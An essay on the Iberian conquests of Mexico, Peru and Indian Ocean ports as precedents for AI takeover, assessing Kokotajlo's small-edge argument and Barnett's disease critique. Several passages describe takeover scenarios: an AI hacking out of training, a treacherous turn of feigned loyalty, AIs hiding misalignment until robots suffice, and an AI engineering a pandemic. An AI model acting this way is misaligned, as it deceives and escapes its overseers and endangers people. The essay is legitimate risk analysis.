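# The Iberian conquests of the Aztec, Inca and Indian Ocean states as precedents for AI takeover

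## The three conquests and why AI researchers discuss them

Between 1505 and 1572, small forces from Spain and Portugal overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas and took several of the main trading ports of the Indian Ocean. Hernán Cortés and his allies destroyed the Aztec Empire between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the ruler of the Inca Empire in 1532 and took its capital a year later, though an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572. Afonso de Albuquerque seized Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515. None of the three men led more than about 2,000 Europeans in any battle.

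Historians have argued about the causes ever since. More recently, the conquests have entered a debate about artificial intelligence, largely through *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, a blog post by Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) for the research group AI Impacts. Kokotajlo argued that the conquests make an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain effective control over human affairs against human wishes, more plausible than many people think. According to this small-edge argument, if a few hundred men with modest advantages in technology and strategy could bring down a society of millions, an AI with modest advantages might do the same. Kokotajlo wrote that he was no historian, and much of the later dispute concerns whether he had the history right.

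### Mexico, 1519–1521

In 1519 central Mexico was divided into city-states, each with its own ruler. The Nahua, the main people of the region, called such a state an altepetl. The Aztec Empire was an alliance of three of them, Tenochtitlan, Texcoco and Tlacopan, which took tribute from others and mostly left local rulers in place. Tenochtitlan, the island city of the Mexica, led the alliance and had perhaps 200,000 people. The Mexica had never subdued Tlaxcala, a confederation to the east that became the Spaniards' chief ally.

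Cortés left Cuba in February 1519 and landed on the Gulf coast in April. He allied with the Totonacs of Cempoala and marched inland in August. The Tlaxcalans attacked him, and the Spaniards lost about a fifth of their men and half their cavalry in 18 days of fighting. Tlaxcala then offered peace and joined them. On 8 November the Mexica ruler, Moctezuma II, received Cortés in Tenochtitlan. Cortés claimed to have taken Moctezuma prisoner soon afterwards, but modern scholars suspect he did so some months later.

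In the spring of 1520 the governor of Cuba sent some 900 men under Pánfilo de Narváez to subdue Cortés. Cortés went to the coast, defeated Narváez in a night attack and took most of his men into his own army. While he was away, his deputy Pedro de Alvarado massacred Mexica nobles at a religious festival, and the city revolted. Moctezuma died in the uprising, and the sources differ on who killed him. On the night of 30 June 1520 the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans fought their way out. Estimates of the Spanish dead range from about 400 to 1,200.

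The Spaniards retreated to Tlaxcala, an independent state whose warriors had marched with Cortés since the previous autumn. Because of this alliance, the Spaniards never entered Tenochtitlan alone. Kokotajlo is wrong to date the alliance to this retreat and to describe Tlaxcala as a city that was thinking of rebelling.

Smallpox reached the capital that autumn, and Moctezuma's successor Cuitláhuac died in December, perhaps of the disease. By the end of the month Cortés was back in the valley with a largely native army. Tlaxcalan labourers built him thirteen small warships for the lake. The allies began a siege in May 1521, and Tenochtitlan surrendered on 13 August.

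### Peru, 1532–1572

The Incas were originally the people of the Cusco valley in highland Peru. According to Lakeman's blog essay *Conquest of the Incas*, which draws on popular history, about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled 8 to 10 million subjects in a state that stretched from modern Colombia to Chile. They called it Tawantinsuyu. It was more tightly organised than the Aztec Empire, with Inca governors in the provinces, an enormous road network and a labour tax of three months' work a year from each able-bodied man. Below the governors, hereditary local lords called kurakas kept much of their authority.

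The Inca ruler Huayna Capac died in the 1520s, probably in an epidemic, and two of his sons, Huascar and Atahualpa, fought a civil war over the succession. Atahualpa's side had nearly won when Pizarro arrived on the coast in 1532 with 168 soldiers.

On 15 November the Spaniards reached Cajamarca, a highland town where Atahualpa was camped with an army they estimated at 40,000 or more. Pizarro invited him to a meeting, and Atahualpa came the next afternoon with several thousand attendants. The Spaniards, hidden around the plaza, attacked with cannon and cavalry, dragged him from his litter and killed between 2,000 and 6,000 of his people. No Spaniard died. Atahualpa paid a huge ransom in gold and silver, but Pizarro had him executed in July 1533 and took Cusco that November.

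The Spaniards then governed through Inca rulers they chose. One of these, Manco Inca, rebelled in 1536 and besieged Cusco for most of a year. He failed to retake it, withdrew to Vilcabamba in the mountains to the north-west, and set up a smaller Inca state there. The conquerors spent much of the next two decades fighting one another. Vilcabamba fell only in 1572, when forces under the viceroy Francisco de Toledo captured its last ruler, Túpac Amaru.

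### The Indian Ocean, 1505–1515

The Portuguese faced several states rather than a single empire. Hormuz was a small kingdom on an island at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, rich from the trade that passed through. Goa, on India's west coast, belonged to the Sultanate of Bijapur, whose southern neighbour and rival, the Hindu empire of Vijayanagara, sided with the Portuguese. The Sultanate of Malacca controlled the strait between India and China. The Portuguese also faced larger Muslim powers, chiefly Mamluk Egypt and, after 1517, the Ottomans. (The Mughals, whom Kokotajlo also lists, founded their Indian empire in 1526, after Albuquerque's death.) All these states had steel, horses and gunpowder, and in several battles Albuquerque's opponents had more cannon than he did.

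Portuguese ships first reached India in 1498, and in 1505 King Manuel I sent a viceroy to stay. The Portuguese came to plan on holding the narrow places through which the trade had to pass: Aden for the Red Sea, Hormuz for the Persian Gulf and Malacca for the route to China. In September 1507 Albuquerque forced Hormuz to submit with six ships and 460 men, but he could not keep it. As governor of Portuguese India he took Goa early in 1510, lost it to a Bijapuri army of more than 40,000, and retook it on 25 November. He captured Malacca in August 1511 but failed to take Aden in 1513. In 1515 he returned to Hormuz and secured it with a fortress. He died at sea off Goa that December.

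Kokotajlo writes that Albuquerque had completed the plan by 1513, but the Portuguese took Hormuz two years later and never took Aden, which controlled access to the Red Sea. They did gain the Estado da Índia, the crown's network of forts, ports and fleets, which eventually ran from East Africa to the Moluccas. According to World History Encyclopedia's *Estado da India*, forts protected the settlements while an armed fleet permanently patrolled the ocean. The forts and fleet let the Portuguese force merchant ships to buy a pass, the cartaz, before they sailed.

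### The scale of the three campaigns

Estimates of Cortés's first force run from about 400 soldiers in Lakeman to about 600 men in Macmillan's *The Conquest of Mexico*, a textbook account. Some of the gap may come from differences in who was counted as a soldier. The population totals are much less certain, since they are modern reconstructions and other estimates differ widely. Figures for enemy armies come largely from the victors, who had reasons to inflate them.

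| | Mexico | Peru | Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| European force at the start | 400–600 | 168–180 | 460 (Hormuz, 1507) |
| European force later | about 1,000–1,400 at the siege of Tenochtitlan | over 1,000 in all, rarely more than 500 in one place | about 1,500–1,700 at Goa and Malacca |
| Opposing side | an empire of about 6 million | an empire of about 8–10 million | separate states, with armies of roughly 8,000 to more than 40,000 |
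| Time taken | 28 months, from landing to surrender | 1 year from Cajamarca to Cusco; 40 years to the fall of Vilcabamba | 8 years, from the first attack on Hormuz to its final capture |
| Held at the end | Tenochtitlan and most of its tribute empire | the Inca heartland by the 1530s, Vilcabamba in 1572 | Goa, Malacca, Hormuz and other coastal forts; no inland empire |

The table leaves out native allies, who at Tenochtitlan outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. It also compares different kinds of conquest, since Cortés and Pizarro ended up ruling the populations listed in their columns, whereas Albuquerque took harbours and had no prospect of ruling India.

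### Private ventures under royal licence

The Spanish expeditions were private ventures authorised by the Crown, not royal armies. Vallen, a historian of Spanish exploration, describes the usual legal instrument, the capitulación, as a contract that let a private person act on the Crown's behalf. According to Hennessy's *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (1993), a leader with state authorisation recruited volunteers, and the leading members shared the costs as partners. The Crown took a fifth of the booty, and everyone on the expedition had a claim under agreed rules, with horsemen receiving a double share.

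Pizarro's case fits this pattern. According to PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas*, the queen signed his licence "to discover and conquer Peru" at Toledo on 26 July 1529. It made him governor and gave him a salary, from which he had to pay troops, a mayor, a doctor and an apothecary. He had to raise the money for the expedition himself, and many of his men bought their equipment on credit.

Cortés had no such licence. The governor of Cuba, Diego Velázquez, had sent him to trade for gold and come home. His men founded a town on the coast, set up a council and wrote directly to the king, bypassing Velázquez, to say that the land was too rich just to trade with. Fitch (2004), in *Cortés Defends His Decision to Conquer Mexico*, warns that this letter is a difficult source because a committee loyal to Cortés wrote it after he had disobeyed his orders.

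In *Más una cuestión de análisis que de opinión*, Martínez Saldaña (2021) examined the surviving accounts and found that Cortés financed his fleet through partnerships and loans, not out of his own pocket as an old story has it. Velázquez's secretary and the royal accountant in Cuba backed Cortés's appointment in return for a share of his winnings, and merchants supplied cash and goods on credit. His recorded purchases and debts come to 42,437 pesos, or about 195 kilograms of gold. According to one participant, the king contributed nothing.

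In his comparison with AI, Kokotajlo treats the conquests as cases of non-state groups defeating states. That is roughly right for Mexico and Peru, although both expeditions could draw on a colonial economy a few weeks' sail away. Ships carrying men, horses and munitions reached Veracruz in July 1521, during the siege of Tenochtitlan. The description does not fit Albuquerque, a royal governor who commanded the king's fleets.

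### The view that the precedents challenge

Those who cite the conquests are responding to a view they attribute to AI researchers such as Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. According to this view, nobody can take over the world without first having more power than the rest of the world combined. A would-be ruler can get that much power only by starting out enormous, as the United States or China would, or by growing much faster than everyone else for a time. An AI might grow that fast through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems. But on this view, such an explosion would probably spread across many companies and countries, so no single AI would gain enough of a lead.

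The conquests are evidence against the premise that taking over requires more power than everyone else combined. Cortés ended up in charge of Mexico without having that much power.

How much the conquests prove depends on what kind of advantage the Spaniards had. Overwhelming superiority can mean being stronger than all possible opponents together, or having weapons they cannot counter. The Spaniards lacked the first kind, but some writers think steel and horses gave them something close to the second. If so, the conquests show only that the overwhelmingly superior side wins, which nobody denied. But if the Mexica and the Incas were near-peers, meaning rivals close enough in ability to learn, copy and fight back, the conquests are evidence against the premise that takeover requires overwhelming superiority.

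### Where the disagreements lie

Specialists disagree about the size of the military gap. Hennessy lists the usual advantages in weapons, from steel swords to war dogs, but adds that they shrank once the weapons became familiar. Guns were slow and needed dry powder, and horses were a hindrance in forests and narrow passes.

Weapons were only one factor. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest*, a short account of Peru, attributes the conquest to superior technology, local alliances, Old World diseases and the Inca civil war. Any of the last three could undercut the argument that a small edge is enough for conquest. If smallpox was decisive, the conquerors needed luck that an AI might not have. If native armies did most of the fighting, it is unclear whether a small force conquered Mexico or one Mexican coalition beat another and then lost power to its Spanish allies.

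The lesson we draw about small forces also depends on which cases we count. Hennessy points out that peoples on the edges of the Spanish empire, such as those in southern Chile and northern Mexico, fought the Spaniards to a standstill, some of them for centuries. Even where the Spaniards won, explaining how they took a capital doesn't explain how they ruled a continent. By Hennessy's count, Spain held the Aztec and Inca heartlands for some 250 years, with hardly any standing army, while the Portuguese lost most of their ports much sooner. How long control lasts matters for the AI comparison too, because a takeover that lasted a decade would be a different event from one that lasted three centuries.

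The remaining dispute is about AI itself. Cortés needed food, sleep and interpreters, and he belonged to the same species as the people he fought. Another essay that uses him as a model, *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, explicitly assumes that attempts to give AI systems acceptable goals fail, that several AIs with differing interests compete, that some of them foresee losing ground to the others, and that none quickly gains an overwhelming lead. A reader could accept everything the small-edge argument claims about the sixteenth century and still reject one of these assumptions.

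## The argument that a small edge is enough

Kokotajlo's 2020 post moves from a claim about history to a conclusion about AI. Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque each led a small force that quickly gained control of places far richer and more populous than the force itself.
2. Their technology and strategy were better than their opponents', but not by much.
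3. Three such successes, by men from one small part of the world within 30 years, are too many to put down to luck or rare talent.
4. An AI could have an edge of about the same size over humans.
5. So an AI could take over without god-like technology, and without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined.

Kokotajlo words the conclusion more cautiously, saying only that a takeover by a small AI "in mildly favorable circumstances" is less implausible than people sometimes think. Cortés's conquest alone refutes the claim that a conqueror must be stronger than everyone else combined. But to show that an AI takeover is likely, we would need to know how often small forces with small advantages win, and we can't learn that from three successes. Kokotajlo tries to address this problem with premise 3. He anticipates the charge of cherry-picking and replies that the Aztec and Inca empires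 were the two biggest in the Americas.

### The "China argument"

Kokotajlo was answering Grace, Christiano and people at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. In a December 2021 review of his own post, he wrote that quite a few people he respected seemed to think an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need god-like powers to take over the world.

Kokotajlo argues that history is full of conquerors who were weaker than everyone else put together. He is replying to one version of the opposing view, which he calls the China argument and thinks gets conquest wrong. According to this argument, an AGI would have to be far more capable than the most powerful human to take over the world, because China is already far more capable than any one person and still can't do it.

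Cortés held a much smaller share of the power in Mexico than China holds in the world today, so a small share of power can't be the only reason China couldn't take over the world. China's rivals have also watched it for decades, many are allied with one another, and several have nuclear weapons, whereas the rulers of Mexico had only months to prepare for an enemy they had never met. An AI might still need god-like powers to defeat opponents as well prepared as China's rivals, so a weaker form of the China argument holds.

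### Four handicaps

Most of the post describes disadvantages that the conquerors overcame, each with a possible counterpart for AI.

Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque had only a tiny share of the resources. By Kokotajlo's estimate, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and neither Spain nor Portugal sent anything close to its full strength. Kokotajlo admits that Cortés and Pizarro may have needed their claim to represent a powerful state to get a hearing at all. In a later comment he added that all three commanders benefited from the belief that more Europeans were on the way. Cortés was partly bluffing, since the next Spanish army to arrive had come to arrest him. Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could similarly tell people that every later AI would give the same advice, so they could either go along with this one or do without AI.

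The conquistadors' technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not much better. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a five-minute talk from June 2020, Kokotajlo said that Spanish guns took two minutes to reload and that the men mostly fought with swords. An audience member suggested that armour the Aztecs couldn't pierce was a kind of god-like power, because it let one side hurt the other without being hurt. Kokotajlo answered that many Spaniards swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and that the expedition was nearly destroyed several times. He still thought armour had played a large part in the victory, but as an improvement on something the Aztecs already had.

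The AI equivalents he proposes are similarly modest, such as better software for piloting drones, aiming missile defences, breaking into computers and writing propaganda. In the talk, he described a rifle that fires by itself when it is pointing at the target. In a comment on the post, he also put the required gap in intelligence fairly low, guessing that an AI could take over if it exceeded the best human minds by as much as they exceed the average person.

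The conquerors also knew little about the places they invaded. Cortés set out on rumours of a wealthy empire, without knowing what weapons or tactics he would meet, and learned as he went. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that realises it is in a training environment and hacks its way out, knowing only a few general facts about its makers. He argues that such an AI could still be dangerous if it learned quickly.

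Kokotajlo was most astonished that the conquerors were fighting one another. Both the Spaniards and the Portuguese quarrelled among themselves. Albuquerque, for example, took Malacca against the orders of a Portuguese rival and later lost his post to intrigues at home. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited these quarrels by allying with one set of Europeans against another and prevailing. He answers that cunning was part of the reason but "mostly other things" were, and that the Europeans were presumably united in the ways that mattered. This doesn't explain much. In Mexico, at least, Cortés's quarrel with Narváez ended up helping him, because he absorbed most of Narváez's men. Kokotajlo nevertheless expects AIs to coordinate well enough to conquer the world even while competing fiercely. If he is right, we can't rely on rival AIs to keep each other in check.

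### Conquest as a diplomatic process

Kokotajlo also explains in the talk how so few people could beat so many. He starts from what he calls the simple model, in which an AI that begins in a laboratory with few resources must somehow become more powerful than the rest of the world.

He thinks this misdescribes how takeovers work. In his model, a military takeover is a diplomatic process in which the conqueror convinces people to obey, partly by winning battles and partly by offering a better Schelling point than rival claimants. A Schelling point is an option that people choose because each expects the others to choose it, as when nobles back a claimant to the throne because they think everyone else will. The conqueror doesn't have to defeat every rival at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle and some rivals change sides without a fight.

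Suppose a coalition starts with 500 people and doubles with each success. It would have 1,000 members after one success, 16,000 after five and 128,000 after eight. At each step it would only have to beat or win over a group about as large as itself, rather than the whole country.

In the same example, a small edge would matter if a single defeat ended the attempt. With a 50% chance of winning each contest, the coalition wins all eight about 0.4% of the time. With an 80% chance, it wins all eight about 17% of the time, and with a 90% chance, about 43%. A moderate advantage in each contest therefore makes a large difference over the series, but even at 90% the coalition is more likely to fail than succeed.

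Cortés's coalition grew much less evenly than this. Tlaxcala brought in thousands of warriors at once, and the flight from Tenochtitlan in June 1520 would have ended the campaign if the Tlaxcalans had turned on him. By the final siege, according to Kokotajlo, Cortés had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies. It is less clear why the founders in the model stay in charge. In the example, the original 500 make up less than half a percent of the final coalition, and any of the larger partners might have disagreed about who should rule.

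One reader of Kokotajlo's talk wanted to extend the model by expressing the Spanish advantage as a multiplier. Given a list of the Spaniards' assets, this reader would have expected them to beat a force perhaps ten times their size, but they beat empires about 10,000 times their size. Another reader objected that a multiplier was the wrong tool because, if each conquest helps with the next, conquest spreads more like an epidemic. Once the edge passes some threshold, how far conquest goes depends more on how many people there are to conquer than on how big the edge is. The commenter compared this to the richest people in the world, who are good enough to stay on top of a business that can grow to the size of the world economy, but not a million times cleverer or harder-working than average. In a world a thousand times bigger, they would be roughly a thousand times richer. The first reader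 agreed and dropped the multiplier.

If this argument is right, the size of human society offers little protection. In the doubling example, a population ten times larger means only three or four more steps. It is hard to know whether an AI's edge would be above the threshold, and the conquests don't establish where the threshold is.

People also disagreed about whether conquest strengthens the conqueror. A sceptic argued that holding new territory ties down troops and that conquered people don't readily become soldiers for the conqueror. Others answered that Cortés sent native armies against neighbouring peoples almost as soon as Tenochtitlan had fallen. The sceptic then asked why nobody had ever conquered the whole world, and the replies pointed to slow communication, language barriers and weakening loyalty in large empires. According to one commenter's rough survey, premodern empires tended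 to peak at about 60 million people, and the Mongol empire, which reached about 110 million, split up within a generation. Conquests can therefore build on each other very quickly, but in every premodern case something stopped the expansion well short of the whole world.

Based on the diplomatic model, Kokotajlo imagines an AI takeover as a war between humans and other humans who have AI advisers, rather than between humans and robots. The side with the advisers wins, and by the end the advisers have somehow become the real rulers, with obedient humans putting down everyone else's rebellions. He also sees Cortés and Pizarro as precedents for a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates with people until it is strong enough to betray them.

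### Five hundred local warriors

Kokotajlo argues that better equipment does not fully explain the conquests, so the lesson for AI is not simply that whoever has the better weapons wins. He imagines that Cortés had found 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment, trained them to use it expertly, and left. Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concludes that the Spaniards also had what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning.

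But the 500 warriors in the thought experiment differ from the Spaniards in more than cunning. They would have had no ships bringing fresh horses and gunpowder, no reinforcements from Cuba and no distant king to invoke. They would also have belonged to an altepetl with enemies of its own, whereas the Spaniards came from outside the local feuds. Any of these differences might have made them fail, even if they were as cunning as the Spaniards.

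The outcome also depends a lot on whose warriors they were. Five hundred men without a state behind them would probably have failed, but five hundred Tlaxcalans would have had Tlaxcala's large army with them. An army with a core of men with steel, guns and horses would have been fairly similar to the coalition that took Tenochtitlan in 1521. If Tlaxcala could have won that way, then the equipment and an ordinary local state would have been enough. Kokotajlo didn't treat his answer as certain. When a commenter argued that the military gap had been overwhelming, he replied that he could be convinced that the 500 would have succeeded.

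### Cunning as experience

It would be odd if Spain and Portugal had simply produced a generation of unusually cunning men, and Kokotajlo doesn't suggest that they did. In his view, the conquerors had experience of this sort of encounter and the people they attacked had none. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. The Portuguese, he writes, had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for more than a hundred years. (It was closer to ninety, counting from their capture of Ceuta in 1415.)

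This helps explain how the conquerors made good decisions while knowing so little about the places they invaded. Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexica politics, but he had lived through the Spanish conquest of the Caribbean and knew how such invasions tended to go. "Very little data" therefore overstates one of the four handicaps, because the conquerors had general knowledge about invasions that their opponents didn't.

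The experience explanation works best for Peru. Pizarro set out a decade after the fall of Tenochtitlan, seized the Inca ruler at a meeting, and tried to govern through him, much as Cortés claimed to have done with Moctezuma. Jared Diamond suggested that writing gave the Spaniards this kind of advantage, since literate people can study what others have done. Commenters on the talk pointed out that Pizarro was illiterate, that the Aztecs also had writing, and that the Incas understood deception. Pizarro didn't need books to learn from Cortés, because he was living in the Americas during the conquest of Mexico. The explanation is weaker for Albuquerque. Hormuz and Malacca lived on trade with foreigners and had long dealt with them, although they had less experience with foreigners who wanted to control the trade by force.

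Kokotajlo offered Japan as a contrasting case. When Commodore Matthew Perry arrived in 1853 to force the country open to American ships, Japan was far behind in military technology, yet it kept its independence and later modernised. Kokotajlo attributed this to the lack of an experience gap. Japan's government had followed events abroad through the Dutch and Chinese merchants it admitted to Nagasaki, and the Dutch had warned it that Perry was coming. Before checking, Kokotajlo predicted that the Japanese emperor had stayed well away from the negotiations. He found that the emperor was a figurehead, but that the man who governed had kept his distance.

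The comparison between Perry and Cortés is only weak evidence, because Perry wanted a treaty and access to ports, while Cortés wanted the country. Kokotajlo warned against relying on it too much, and thought that Japanese unity or American restraint might matter more. He was also wrong to say that Japan avoided a change of regime. The Tokugawa shogunate, which had ruled since 1603, fell in 1868, though to Japanese opponents.

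The explanation is hard to apply to AI, since presumably no AI has experience of taking over the world. Kokotajlo answers that superior intelligence might bring the same benefits as experience. He adds that if he is wrong and the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes even stronger, because they won with less. That doesn't follow, because something else must then have made the difference, and the obvious candidates are a larger military gap, epidemics, native allies and luck. Each of those would make the conquests weaker evidence that a small edge is enough.

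### The predictions Kokotajlo made before reading further

Kokotajlo based the original post on Wikipedia articles. After it attracted attention, he decided to read some history, and first published predictions of what he would find to guard against rationalising afterwards. He then graded them himself. The table gives his main predictions and the probability he assigned to each.

| Prediction | Probability | His own verdict |
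|---|---|---|
| Disease killed Cortés's allies and enemies in numbers within a factor of ten of each other | 80% | Yes, though his source gave no figures |
| Cortés had more than a 10% chance of winning without the disease | 80% | Yes, possibly more than 50% |
| Disease helped the Spaniards to keep control afterwards | 60% | Somewhere between ambiguous and no |
| Cortés knew more about earlier encounters between Europeans and Americans than Aztec leaders did | 90% | Probably, but less clearly than he expected |
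| The Aztecs understood Spanish weapons and tactics less well than the Spaniards understood theirs | 80% | Yes |
| The Aztecs were at a disadvantage in diplomatic cunning | 65% | Unclear |
| Steel armour mattered most, then horses, steel weapons and guns | 20% | No, horses came first |
| Disease helped Pizarro mainly by reducing native numbers and starting a civil war | 70% | Yes |
| Pizarro designed his strategy to learn from Cortés | 90% | Yes, he even interviewed Cortés |
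| The Incas knew nothing of the Aztecs' fate | 50% | Yes |

Kokotajlo took the results as support for his post, but they support some parts better than others. The evidence from Mexico was mixed on his most distinctive claim, which was about cunning. He was surprised by how good the Aztecs' intelligence-gathering was from the moment Cortés entered their territory, and he couldn't decide whether their mistakes had been unreasonable given what they knew. For Peru he found what he expected. Atahualpa let the Spaniards pass the forts and then walked into the ambush with unarmed attendants. After his capture, his subjects kept obeying his orders. Kokotajlo thought that rulers who knew what had happened in Mexico would have avoided these mistakes.

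A commenter who praised the exercise pointed out that its criteria for judging the predictions were vague. Several predictions were about what Kokotajlo himself would conclude, so he had a stake in the outcomes he was judging. He also relied mainly on William Prescott's histories of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, first published in the 1840s. Another reader warned him that historians had since gained access to many more documents, and recommended newer work.

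Kokotajlo judged that Cortés could have won without smallpox partly because, in Prescott's account, Cortés had already ruled Mexico through the captive Moctezuma for several months before the disease arrived. But if Cortés took Moctezuma prisoner some months later than he claimed, he had much less control before the epidemic than Kokotajlo assumed.

After Matthew Barnett and others argued that epidemics had been decisive, Kokotajlo added a caveat to the post, saying that small forces could take over at least in times of chaos and disruption. He later withdrew the caveat, writing that he had read "three giant history books" and that his original claims were correct. The books were Prescott's volume, Charles Mann's *1493*, and one about the Portuguese whose title he couldn't remember when a reader asked.

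Kokotajlo's own findings on Peru suggest the opposite. The prediction he marked as correct was that Pizarro would have done just as well against a smaller population that was also in the middle of a bloody civil war. That prediction still includes a civil war, which is exactly the kind of disruption the caveat described. Kokotajlo had a better defence in the comments, which would have let him keep the caveat. He argued there that civil wars, unrest and wars between great powers are common enough that the caveat weakens his argument very little.

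### Later versions of the argument

In his December 2021 review, Kokotajlo said that he still endorsed the post and thought it had had some effect on the debate. To show that the question still mattered, he cited a report on power-seeking AI by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith gave what Kokotajlo called "a mere 40%" chance that misaligned AI systems, meaning ones whose goals conflict with what their makers intended, would take over if they had already escaped human control, sought power and caused at least a trillion dollars of damage.

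An AI at that stage is like Cortés after he had landed in Mexico and won his first battles. Kokotajlo's model implies that early victories make later ones easier, but a trillion dollars of damage would also alert everyone to the danger. Moctezuma had heard about Cortés's victories on the march inland and still received him in the city. Governments may not be as slow to treat an AI as an enemy, and disagreement about this could explain much of the gap between Carlsmith's figure and a higher one.

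*Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, the January 2024 post that assumes several competing AIs, adds a pressure that the original argument left out. An AI that expects its rivals to overtake it has a reason to act before it is sure of winning. Cortés was in a similar position. Velázquez was trying to remove him, and if Cortés had waited for better odds, he would probably have lost Mexico to someone else. Kokotajlo had argued that an AI with a small edge might succeed, and competition is a reason it might try before its edge grows. Early attempts would presumably also fail more often, and the failures would give people a warning.

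*AI 2027*, a more recent scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with Scott Alexander and other colleagues, describes AIs that are able to wait. In one of its two endings, misaligned AIs pretend to be loyal while they spread through the economy. They don't want to fight humans who still maintain their computers, so they act openly only once robots and automated factories could keep going without people. The scenario reaches that point about a year after large numbers of superintelligent AIs arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander in April 2025, guessed that it would take more like ten years. On either timeline, the AIs would have a far greater advantage than Cortés had when he landed. The scenario doesn't contradict the 2020 post, since an AI that could win with a small edge might still prefer to wait for a large one.

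Parts of the older argument reappear in the interview. Kokotajlo told Patel that small AI startups with a clear aim and a few excellent researchers had repeatedly beaten big companies with more staff and computing power. The two also disagreed about whether intelligence can replace experience. Patel said that if he wanted to industrialise the Roman Empire, he would rather send back people who knew how history had gone than a superintelligence that knew nothing about it. Kokotajlo preferred the superintelligence, which he thought could work out much of the general direction from first principles and would need fewer attempts to learn the rest. If the conquerors' cunning came from experience, the small-edge argument depends on Kokotajlo being right. The conquests don't show whether he is, because Cortés and Pizarro had the experience, and nobody has shown that they were more intelligent than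 the people they defeated.

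## The view that epidemics decided the American conquests

Kokotajlo says the main criticism of his post was that he had underrated disease. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its risks, argued at length in the comments in 2020 that Old World diseases had wrecked the Aztec and Inca states, and that Spanish technology and strategy had mattered little. If he is right, the conquests are poor evidence that a small advantage is enough for a takeover, and their lesson for AI is about pandemics.

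### The case for disease

Barnett believed he was reporting a consensus among historians. Until the 1960s, he wrote, most of them had explained the conquests through the personalities of rulers and the habits of whole peoples. Alfred Crosby helped shift the explanation towards epidemics with an article in 1967 and then with *The Columbian Exchange*. Jared Diamond brought the idea to a wide audience in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*.

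Proponents of this view start with livestock. People in Europe, Asia and Africa had lived alongside herd animals for thousands of years and had caught many diseases from them. By 1500 smallpox was so common in Spain that nearly everyone had it as a child, and survivors were immune for life. The peoples of the Americas kept few domestic animals and had never been exposed to smallpox. Historians call an outbreak in such a population a virgin-soil epidemic. Adults fall ill as well as children, all at about the same time.

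Barnett cited estimates that Old World diseases killed 90–95% of the native population. In the accounts he relied on, disease had destroyed the Aztec army's chain of command by the time Cortés returned to Tenochtitlan. In the same accounts, smallpox spread along the Inca roads ahead of Pizarro and started the civil war by killing the ruler Huayna Capac and his heir.

Barnett accepted that small groups with slight advantages can sometimes take over large areas, but denied that such advantages are often sufficient on their own. He suggested that even a technologically primitive tribe could have taken over if it had been immune to a disease that was killing everyone else. Kokotajlo found this very implausible. An AI can't catch human diseases, so a pandemic would leave it unharmed, much as the epidemics left the Spaniards. Barnett therefore wanted people to study whether an AI could create one.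 Kokotajlo agreed that an AI smarter than humans probably could, but thought his own argument still held.

### Mexico before and after smallpox

Smallpox reached Mexico about a year after Cortés did. McCaa (1995), in *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe*, used Spanish and native sources to trace its route. Smallpox landed near Veracruz in April or May 1520 with Narváez's fleet. A royal judge on board blamed the Cuban natives brought as auxiliaries, while later chroniclers blamed an African slave. The disease moved slowly inland through Tepeaca and Tlaxcala and reached Tenochtitlan in September or October.

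By then Cortés had already won over Tlaxcala, entered Tenochtitlan, taken Moctezuma prisoner and absorbed the army that came to stop him, so smallpox can't explain those successes. It probably can't explain why Tlaxcala stood by him after the Spaniards fled Tenochtitlan on 30 June 1520. In the weeks after their victory, the Mexica tried to rally the other native states against the Spaniards, but a Tlaxcalan lord named Maxixcatzin persuaded his people to stay loyal to Cortés. Maxixcatzin died of smallpox after that decision.

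The same dates are also a problem for Kokotajlo's argument. Cortés gained control of Tenochtitlan and lost it again, along with a large part of his army, before the disease reached the city. He took it for good only after the disease had arrived. Kokotajlo answers that the Spaniards had provoked the revolt and that it might never have happened. That is possible, but a few hundred men ruling a city through a captive had little room for mistakes.

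Around 1555, Nahua elders who had lived through the epidemic described it for the Franciscan friar Bernardino de Sahagún. They said it lasted sixty days in the city and left the Mexica warriors greatly weakened. People covered in pustules lay unable to turn over, and many starved because nobody was well enough to feed them. Cuitláhuac, who had driven the Spaniards out, died in late November or early December after a reign of eighty days. The historian Francis Brooks claimed in 1993 that no source gives smallpox as the cause of his death, but McCaa found several that do, including native annals and a Spanish chronicle finished before 1526.

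A new Mexica ruler normally raided subject towns soon after taking power to show that he could enforce obedience. When Cuitláhuac died, his young successor, Cuauhtémoc, had no time to do this, because Cortés returned to the valley within weeks and began taking the subject towns one at a time, often by diplomacy. According to Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier in Cortés's army, the Spaniards entered Texcoco unopposed in January 1521 partly because many of its warriors were still too weak to fight.

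The epidemic seems to have damaged Tenochtitlan's hold over other towns more than it damaged command within the city. Kokotajlo thought the change of ruler had mattered little because Cuauhtémoc was about as competent as Cuitláhuac, but even a very able ruler would have needed time to secure the towns' allegiance. Barnett's picture of a broken chain of command doesn't fit well, because the Mexica chose a new ruler, kept an army in the field, and held out in their city from May until 13 August 1521. The epidemic there had ended about five months before the siege began.

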